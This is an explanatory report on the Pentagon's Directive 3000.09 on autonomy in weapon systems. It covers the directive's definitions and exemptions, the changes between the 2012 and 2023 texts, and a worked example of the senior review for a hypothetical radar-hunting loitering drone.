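# The 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems (DoD Directive 3000.09): What It Covers and What It Leaves Out

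## What the directive is and how it classifies weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's internal rule on weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human input. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by how much they do on their own and sets standards for their design, testing and use, but it bans no type of weapon. Some of the more autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, and the 2023 text does not mention large general-purpose AI models such as Claude and GPT.

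### An order the Pentagon gives itself

The Pentagon sets out its own policy in documents called issuances, and a directive is one type of issuance. Under the rules in force in 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), issuances were the main way for the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense to make policy for the department. The rules that replaced them in January 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), reserve issuances for matters inside the department. Any direction to the public or to other agencies goes into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. (The administration has also called the department the Department of War since September 2025.)

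Directive 3000.09 binds the armed services, the combatant commands that run operations, and every other part of the Pentagon. It is a department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive under President Biden, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Trump administration could revise or replace it. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, as reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

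The directive does not apply to agencies outside the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted in its review of the 2023 text that the directive does not cover the CIA, despite the agency's active role in using armed drones. The US also has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control. The directive affects weapons manufacturers only indirectly, through the Pentagon's requirements for the weapons it buys.

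Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 directive replaced "shall" with "will" throughout. The group reads "shall" as the language of legal obligation and "will" as closer to a forecast. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department did not intend to change the meaning and was following its style guide. That explanation seems right, since writers following the guide would not use "shall".

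### Why there are two versions

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released their own report. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references.

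Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) in January 2023. The timing was due to the department's issuance rules, under which officials process a document for cancellation on its tenth anniversary unless someone approves an extension. The 2012 version reached its tenth anniversary in November 2022.

By then, parts of the directive no longer matched the department it governed. One of the three officials who had to approve autonomous weapons was the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, a post the Pentagon split in two in 2018. The department had also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in 2022. Scharre, who annotated the new version line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), observed that nobody could tell how the old directive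 and the AI principles fitted together. The technology had changed too. Deep learning took off in the same year that Carter signed the first version. Horowitz also points to the war in Ukraine, where jamming cut the links to remotely piloted systems and made weapons that could operate without those links more attractive.

The 2012 directive restricted neither the development nor the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons, though Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch had described it as "the world's first moratorium" on them. The directive's apparent time limit was the ordinary ten-year life of any Pentagon directive.

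Many people inside the Pentagon made a similar mistake and took the directive as a reason not to build such weapons. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, gave two examples in CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal attack on a person needed a human in the decision, and that he thought this was well within existing policy. Existing policy did not require this, and some of the defensive applications Pelini believed were forbidden were exempt even from the extra review.

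Horowitz told reporters on the day of the release that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was meant partly to build a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Two years later, he conceded that the myths about the directive had persisted after the update.

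### The purpose: fewer unintended engagements

The directive assigns responsibilities across the Pentagon, but its central aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The glossary of the 2023 text defines failure broadly, to include software errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

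The 2023 text added a sentence explaining that to "minimize" the risk means to reduce it to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and that a weapon need not reach the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. It requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

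One of Human Rights Watch's two complaints about this part is that it may be right for a weapon never to engage if it operates without meaningful human control or targets people. Redrafting the glossary would not settle this complaint, because it is a disagreement with the policy itself.

The other complaint concerns the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive defined it as force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 directive says force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that indirect harm, such as harm from damaged civilian infrastructure, is no longer covered. The Pentagon official at the January briefing replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The official's position is stronger, because both versions expressly include excessive collateral damage, and only the new wording covers force that causes no damage, such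 as when an autonomous weapon fires a missile at an airliner and misses.

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". To select a target means to identify it for attack. The standard example is Israel's Harpy drone, which has been around for decades. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for radar emissions that match its onboard library, then homes in on the source and attacks. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, but never see the particular radar it will hit. As CSIS's Allen points out, ordinary software is enough for this. The definition depends on what a weapon does, so a weapon can meet it without machine learning.

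An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can work this way. A sailor normally directs it, but switches it to an automatic mode if more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track. The gun then engages them faster than any human could, with the crew on hand to shut it off.

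A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Most guided weapons in service today are semi-autonomous. For example, a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile, which steers itself to the target. The system can find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones already selected and time the shot, provided that the operator still decides what to attack.

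A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. The 2012 text used the phrase without defining it. Scharre considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the revision because it fixes how much a weapon may do before it counts as autonomous.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about "loops". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, roughly to the semi-autonomous category. A human "on the loop", who watches and can interrupt, is closest to the operator-supervised category. The match is loose, partly because the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by their ability to act alone but semi-autonomous weapons by the intention that they attack only selected targets. The same hardware can meet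 both definitions, so its classification depends partly on how the military intends to use it. For example, Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security they can carry out an entire mission unaided. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to strike.

### What it applies to and what it leaves out

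Paragraph 1.1.a of the 2023 text applies the directive to every organisation within the Pentagon. The directive covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic (such as a missile) or non-kinetic (such as electronic jamming). Although the directive covers design and development, Horowitz says it puts no limits on research, prototyping or experimentation, because the first of the extra approvals is needed only before a weapon enters formal development.

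Paragraph 1.1.b lists seven things to which the directive does not apply:

1. autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
2. unarmed platforms, whether remotely operated or crewed, and whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
3. unguided munitions
4. munitions that the operator guides manually, such as laser- or wire-guided ones
5. mines
6. ordnance that has failed to explode
7. anything that is not a weapon system, however autonomous it may be

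### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The policy section begins with the basic standard that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This standard applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need the extra approval.

The paragraphs below it make the phrase more specific. The weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

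The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and provide plain procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise this judgment, and must keep training and doctrine up to date so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits. Anyone who authorises, directs or carries out an attack must take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

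The directive deliberately does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the setting in which a weapon operates. In 2018, a US delegation said the level can differ even between functions of a single weapon, some of which a computer may perform better than a person. Human Rights Watch objects that this leaves open both what level is appropriate and who decides. It prefers "meaningful human control", the phrase favoured by campaigners and many governments. Horowitz answers that this phrase implies a degree of supervision that unguided weapons, and even many guided weapons already in service, do not have.

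Horowitz reads the standard as requiring an accountable person to make an informed decision before force is used. In one of his cases, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches a future air-to-air missile. Enemy jamming has cut all communications, so nobody can call the missile back after launch. It switches on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys what it finds. Horowitz thinks this meets the standard because the commander and the operator both made their decisions before the missile left the aircraft. In a harder case, a commander sends autonomous aircraft into a war zone with authority to shoot down enemy bombers, and the aircraft decide when they have found one. Horowitz sees the human judgment here in the commander's order and the testing that came before it. He expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight because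 ground battles are cluttered and varied.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in the text, and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose. Such a requirement would also be hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon has used the phrase when it wanted such a rule, as in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons.

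The misreading has persisted since the revision. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong about the directive, but it may be a fair description of practice, at least for offensive weapons. Just Security, writing in July 2026, knew of no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon. The official could also be right in a looser sense, since some human always approves the mission and sends the forces. Horowitz thinks much of the confusion comes from people switching between that sense and the tactical one, in which a human approves each strike. But a missile can pick its own target an hour after a human approves the mission, and the directive has no rule that a person must approve each strike.

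### The wording of 2012 and 2023 compared

Most of the structure carried over. The table lists the differences in definitions, scope and standards, and omits changes to the approval process.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Attacks without further intervention by "a human operator" | Attacks without further intervention by "an operator" |
| "Operator" in the glossary | "A person who operates a weapon system" | "A person who operates a platform or weapon system" |
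| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Unchanged |
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon performs | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it performs |
| Outside interference | "Loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "Unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
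| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a type of target does not count |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets | No such sentence |
| AI | No mention | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles |
| Exclusions | Six | Seven, with the addition of systems that are not weapon systems |

Some of these changes tighten the policy. Scharre notes that the geographic limit, for example, prevents the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that can roam without limits on time and place. Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" loosens the policy, and Scharre and Human Rights Watch agree that the new wording demands less. The missing sentence on lost communications matters less than it might seem, because a drone intended to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous under either version.

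Human Rights Watch objects most to the revision's removal of the word "control" in several places. Its reviewers take the word to cover both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to restrain a weapon. The Pentagon official at the January briefing gave "technical accuracy" as the reason for the change, and said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". In many of the deleted passages, the word referred to an enemy or hacker taking over the weapon. The replacement there, "interfering", is if anything broader, since it includes meddling short of a takeover. Other passages in the 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system" without mentioning outsiders, so they could also describe a weapon that its own crew can no longer control. Human Rights Watch's objection is stronger for these passages, although the directive's wide definition of failure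 still covers such a malfunction.

The change from "human operator" to "operator" looks more alarming, and critics of the directive disagree about it. Human Rights Watch notes the change without objecting and adds that the glossary defines an operator as a person. Its partner at Harvard, the International Human Rights Clinic, inserts "[person]" after "operator" when it quotes the definition.

The objection comes from *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. The article argues that a "person" in law can be a corporation as well as a human being, citing a legal dictionary and a federal wiretapping statute. AI has no legal personality, but a corporation can make its decisions through AI, so a human could activate a non-human operator, which then activates the weapon. The article also quotes Horowitz's remark that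 every change to the directive answered a question somebody had asked, and infers that the word "human" was dropped deliberately.

Scharre had written that an operator is "a person", so there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots". The article quotes this and rejects it, but the directive's wording supports Scharre. The 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, so "human operator" was redundant, and the supposed loophole would have existed for the previous ten years too. The 2023 text also calls for operators to be trained, to understand the controls and to exercise human judgment, which a corporation cannot do.

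The article responds to that last point by arguing that a person who switches on a machine that then switches on the weapon might be said to have exercised the human judgment over the use of force that the directive requires. This worry is harder to dismiss, but it has little to do with the missing word "human". It arises because the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, as the 2012 version did.

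## The senior review, followed through for an attack drone that selects its own targets

Suppose the US Army wants a new loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. Before launch, an officer enters one model of enemy air-defence radar, a 20-kilometre-wide box on the map and a time limit of 30 minutes. The drone searches the box and attacks any radar of that model it finds, without further contact with its crew. Israel's Harpy works in much the same way.

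The drone counts as an autonomous weapon system because the officer chooses only a type of radar, and the drone selects the particular one to attack. No exemption covers it, since it attacks with explosives and does not defend a base, ship or vehicle. The Army therefore has to put it through the senior review. Three top Pentagon officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

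Three officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office deals with buying and maintaining weapons, in the second. The directive sets no deadline for either decision. If any of the three refuses, the Army may not develop or field the drone unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense has waived the review.

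The senior review is in addition to a legal review and ordinary testing. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes the three. Lawyers determine whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, a review the Pentagon has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974. Testers establish what the weapon can do and where it fails. The senior approvers decide whether it satisfies Directive 3000.09, and they rely on much of the same evidence as the lawyers and testers.

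### Who submits the drone, and when

The Army makes the first decision about whether the drone needs a review. Under the 2023 directive, the organisation responsible for a weapon submits it for review. That organisation can be a military department, Special Operations Command, or one of the Pentagon's agencies and field activities. If the Army decides that its drone is exempt or only semi-autonomous, the Pentagon's acquisition guidance is supposed to require the Army to document that decision before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive does not require the Army to show this document to the three approvers.

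An Army team that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 text created. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Pentagon's testing director and the Joint Staff. They must be government employees or serving military personnel, so the drone's manufacturer cannot be a member. The group tells services whether a weapon needs the review and what problems might come up, and it supports the approvers once a review begins, but it has no vote. It also cannot require a service to submit a weapon to it, because the directive has it advise a service only when the service asks.

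The group still fills a gap. Scharre told Breaking Defense, in *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, that the old directive left officials unsure whom to talk to or how to start a review. Under the 2023 directive, they send requests to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz ran at the time.

The first review is due before formal development begins. For a major programme, that is at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work on a weapon. For a smaller programme, which a cheap drone probably would be, it is after the preliminary design review, when engineers check that the basic design can meet its requirements. While the drone is still a research project, the Army can build prototypes and fire them at radars on a test range without submitting anything. Breaking Defense noted that in early 2023 even the most advanced US autonomous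 weapon programmes were still at this experimental stage.

The starting point is harder to identify if the Army uses the "middle tier", a fast route for prototyping and fielding weapons that skips much of the usual acquisition process. The directive's definition for smaller programmes ties the design review to the end of a "technology maturation" phase, which a middle-tier programme may not have. The Army could then argue about when the first review was due. It could not avoid the second review this way, because the definition of fielding expressly includes middle-tier programmes.

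The Pentagon is also setting up a new organisation for weapons like this one. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" that would combine buying drones with using them in operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027. Under a 30 November memo, officials must discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate whatever powers are already available.

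So far the new command has not changed who submits weapons for review, and neither account of the plans mentions Directive 3000.09. Special Operations Command, which unusually buys much of its own equipment, is the only combatant command on the directive's list of submitters. If the new command gets similar buying powers, the Pentagon would probably need to add it to the list. Until then the Army would submit the drone, even if the new command wanted to use it. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth also created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems around the start of July 2026, but that post is not on the list either.

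### The seven checks before formal development

At the first review the drone is a design and perhaps a few prototypes, so most of the evidence is plans and analysis. Paragraph 4.1.c lists seven things the three officials must verify. It does not list the documents that would prove them, but the Army would plausibly need the following for this drone.

1. The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The Army could show the screen on which the officer enters the radar model, the box and the time limit. It should also explain what the officer would know about the area before launch.
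2. The drone must complete its attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. This drone cannot ask, because it has no contact with its crew, so the Army has to show that it breaks off reliably. Engineers would need to explain what it does after 30 minutes if it has found nothing. They would also need to explain what happens if jamming leaves it unsure whether it is still inside the box.
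3. The design and the plans for using it must account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The Army would need data on how often the drone confuses this radar with civilian or friendly ones. A drone that only detects radio signals also cannot see a block of flats next to the radar, so the officer has to deal with that risk when choosing the box.
4. The design must minimise failures and their consequences. Evidence would include a safety analysis, a fuse that arms only after launch, and protection against an enemy who tries to alter the drone's list of targets or take apart a captured one.
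5. The Army must have a plan for testing the drone under realistic conditions. The plan should include an enemy who switches radars off, sets up decoys and jams signals. The worse the consequences of a mistaken attack, the more demanding the tests should be.
6. If the drone uses AI, the Army must have plans to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles. A drone that compares signals with a stored library, using ordinary software, might need little here. One that recognises radars in camera images with a neural network would need records of its training data and a clear statement of what it is for.
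7. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. They would want to know whether the drone can distinguish military from civilian radars well enough, and what limits on its use would make up for any weakness.

Checks 2 and 6 are hard to satisfy for a weapon that nobody can recall. One of the AI principles calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The Army could program the drone to abort automatically under certain conditions, and it could withdraw the remaining stock after a bad attack, but nobody could switch off a drone already in the air. The approvers would have to decide whether those measures are enough. Horowitz's example of an air-to-air missile that nobody can recall suggests that he, at least, would not consider the lack of a communications link disqualifying.

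### Testing, and the office that oversees it

Between the two reviews, the Army develops and tests the drone. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent Pentagon office, sets the standards for realistic testing and for collecting data once a weapon is in service. For major programmes and any others on its oversight list, the office also approves the test plans and judges whether the weapon has met the standards. The services run the tests, and the office gives the Pentagon's leaders and Congress its own assessment. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

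On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office's staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, and 30 after it.

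The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the posts by area, starting from a lower total of 89 civilian posts in May 2025. That total fell to 30 in June and rose to 45 by January 2026. The air warfare team went from 14 posts to 4, then to 6.

The order also cut the oversight office's budget by almost 80%, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the oversight office's funding by two-thirds. The number of weapon programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had been cancelled or merged, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

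Hegseth's order said that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety. The remaining staff were more worried, and told GAO's auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented problems. These employees have an interest in a larger office, but they know its work best, and GAO itself concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee testing.

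The testing office lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields, according to Breaking Defense. Testers would need that expertise to judge the fictional drone, which hunts radars through jamming and decoys. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, and staff feared that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some tests. If the drone were one of the other 95 or so, the Army could write its own test plan without the testing office's approval. The directive would still require rigorous tests, and the senior approvers would still have to check the results, but they would depend heavily on the Army's account of its own weapon.

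The public has also lost a way to check on weapons testing, because by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who signed the letter, demanded the reports' return.

### The seven checks before fielding

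Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. The Army could fly its drones in a large exercise, and train whole units on them, before the second review. But if the Army sends a drone to a war for soldiers to use, calling it a prototype does not exempt it from the review. The 2023 definition applies however the Pentagon acquires the weapon, and it specifically mentions prototyping efforts.

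By this stage the three officials need results, where plans were enough before. Paragraph 4.1.d again has seven checks.

1. The Army must have demonstrated that the drone, its controls, the training and the doctrine allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment and obey the law of war. It could run trials in which ordinary officers plan missions, including some in which the right decision is not to launch.
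2. The safety and security features from the design must now be in place, along with a way of monitoring changes that could cause failures. The Army could show the results of attempts to hack the drone. It would also need a team that watches for changes such as a new civilian radar with a similar signal.
3. Tests must have assessed the drone's performance under realistic conditions, and shown that the Army can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army would submit its test results, with the mistaken attacks as well as the hits. It would also show how long it takes to correct an error in the target library and get the update to every drone.
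4. Adequate training and doctrine must be available, and operators and commanders must use them to understand the drone's limits. Course records and manuals would help, as would tests of whether officers can predict what the drone will do when a radar switches off.
5. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, get clear feedback on the drone's status and know how to turn functions on and off. The Army could run usability trials under time pressure. For this drone the feedback and the off switch work only until launch, so the approvers face the same question as before about a weapon that nobody can recall.
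6. Any use of AI must be consistent with the Pentagon's principles. If the drone has a neural network, the Army would need to show that the planned missions match the uses for which it trained and tested the network.
7. Lawyers must have completed the full legal review, this time using test results and the actual rules for operators.

The second list has no separate check on time and area limits or on risks to non-targets. This is fine for a drone that has already passed the first review. But the directive calls for both reviews when the Pentagon plans to develop and then field a weapon, which suggests that a finished drone bought from a foreign company might need only the second. The approvers would then have to address both issues through the test results, the legal review and the directive's general policy, which requires limits on time and area.

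### When a change means a new review

The approvals cover the drone the officials reviewed and variants close enough to it. The Army needs a new review, at both stages, if a modified version differs "substantially" in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely countermeasures, and the difference takes it outside what the officials approved.

A software update that only saves battery power would not need a new review. Adding armoured vehicles to the list of targets would require one. So would adding a camera and a neural network that let the drone find radars after they have switched off, since both the algorithm and the way it selects targets would be different. It is less clear whether adding a second radar model with a nearly identical signal would require a new review, and the directive does not define "substantially".

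Using the drone in a new environment can matter as much as changing its software. Suppose officials approved it for use over open desert, and a commander now wants to send it over a busy port full of civilian ships with their own radars. The commander would have a weak argument that an identical drone needs no new review. The directive's wording refers to "modified" systems and "variants", but the directive separately requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval.

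The Army also needs the senior review when it turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one. If it gave a semi-autonomous drone software to choose which radars to attack, the new version would need the review unless an exemption applied. Commanders need the same approval to make such a change in the field.

The hardest case is a drone whose AI the Army retrains regularly on new data from the battlefield. The directive encourages this by requiring testers to confirm that they can rapidly reprogram AI systems with new data. But even small changes to training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one. If every retraining needed two rounds of approval by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, the drone would always be out of date.

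Wood and Hamilton want to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, at the companies' discretion, so that preparation for review happens during development. This would help the Army gather evidence earlier and avoid discovering a basic problem at the end, but it would not settle which updates count as substantial.

A better answer may be for the Army to use its first request for approval to ask the officials to approve a range of routine updates in advance, with a fixed set of tests for each update to pass. This could work because the directive compares a new version with the scope of the earlier approval. The disadvantage is that the officials would be approving versions of the drone that do not exist yet, so a lot would depend on the tests. The directive already requires some testing after every change, to make sure that safety features still work. The testing office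 decides when a change needs more, which adds to the work of its reduced staff.

### What is known about reviews so far

The Pentagon apparently put no weapon through the review for more than six years after the first directive. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Deputy Secretary had waived it. The misunderstandings inside the Pentagon suggest a third possibility, that the services did not propose such weapons because they thought policy forbade them.

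Officials became less open around the time of the revision. At the January 2023 briefing, civil society groups asked whether any weapon had gone through the review, and the Pentagon official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson again refused to discuss particular weapons in September 2023. The department did not explain why it could no longer answer a question it had answered in 2019.

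The closest thing to a disclosure came in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and added that the details were classified. The expert also said that the department was putting the rigour of the new version into practice. These remarks may mean that at least one weapon had entered the review, or that the working group had started to advise on possible candidates. They do not prove that the three officials had approved or even considered a weapon.

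The same month, Deputy Secretary Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, which seemed likely to produce weapons for review. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. A drone can indeed fly itself without choosing what to attack, but her statement left open whether some of Replicator's drones could choose. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that in November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

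Later official descriptions are vaguer still. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* stated that the US was "not known to currently have" lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The March 2026 edition dropped that sentence and states instead that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the US is developing such weapons or has already done so. The change could reflect new information, or just more careful wording. Just Security pointed out in July 2026 that the lack of reports that the US has deployed offensive autonomous weapons is not an official denial. Congress may know more, since a recent law requires annual reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

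None of these statements names a weapon that has passed or failed the review. An outsider cannot tell how long the officials take, what evidence they accept or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

### Is the review a barrier or a green light?

Experts have described the senior review in nearly opposite ways. Before the revision, Allen at CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, because they could now see which criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, agreed that the directive makes it easier for the US to develop autonomous weapons, and criticised it for that reason.

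Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist based on rules that already exist. The list for the radar-hunting drone mostly fits that description, since a competent developer would test the drone against decoys, train its operators and get legal advice even without Directive 3000.09. Nothing on either list rules out a weapon that selects its own targets, so for a service that wants such a drone and has good test results, the text is closer to permission than to a ban.

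The review is still a barrier in other ways. Three busy senior officials must sign off twice on a weapon that could attack the wrong target. A programme manager who expects a long wait, or wrongly believes that the answer will be no, might choose to keep a human operator in charge of each attack. Horowitz warns that myths about the directive create imaginary barriers that then become real. This could explain why no reviews had taken place by 2019, but a simpler possibility is that nobody had yet developed a suitable weapon.

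Retraining could make the review a more serious obstacle. A drone with a fixed radar library might need approval only twice in its life, while one that learns from each week's fighting could repeatedly change beyond what the officials approved. Wood and Hamilton see the greatest time pressure here, and they do not think that simplifying the approval process can remove it, because the underlying difficulty is finding out how a changed model behaves. The Army would save some time by dropping the three signatures, but it would still need to know whether this week's version attacks the right radars.

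## The exemptions, tested on ship and base defences that fire automatically

The Phalanx gun on a US warship can pick out and shoot at targets by itself, much as the radar-hunting drone would. The drone needs two rounds of senior approval, but a new version of the gun would probably need none. Paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with three groups of autonomous ones:

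- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other places or vehicles with people in them
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

### How Phalanx and Patriot fire automatically

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for a target, judge the threat, track it, shoot, and check whether the target was destroyed. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of shooting. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes a land-based version that defends against rockets, artillery and mortars. The current version of Phalanx has control stations where crews can identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to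 *Last line of defense*, a description by the manufacturer, RTX.

Patriot is the Army's main air-defence missile system, in service since 1984. Its radar detects objects and its computer classifies them, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

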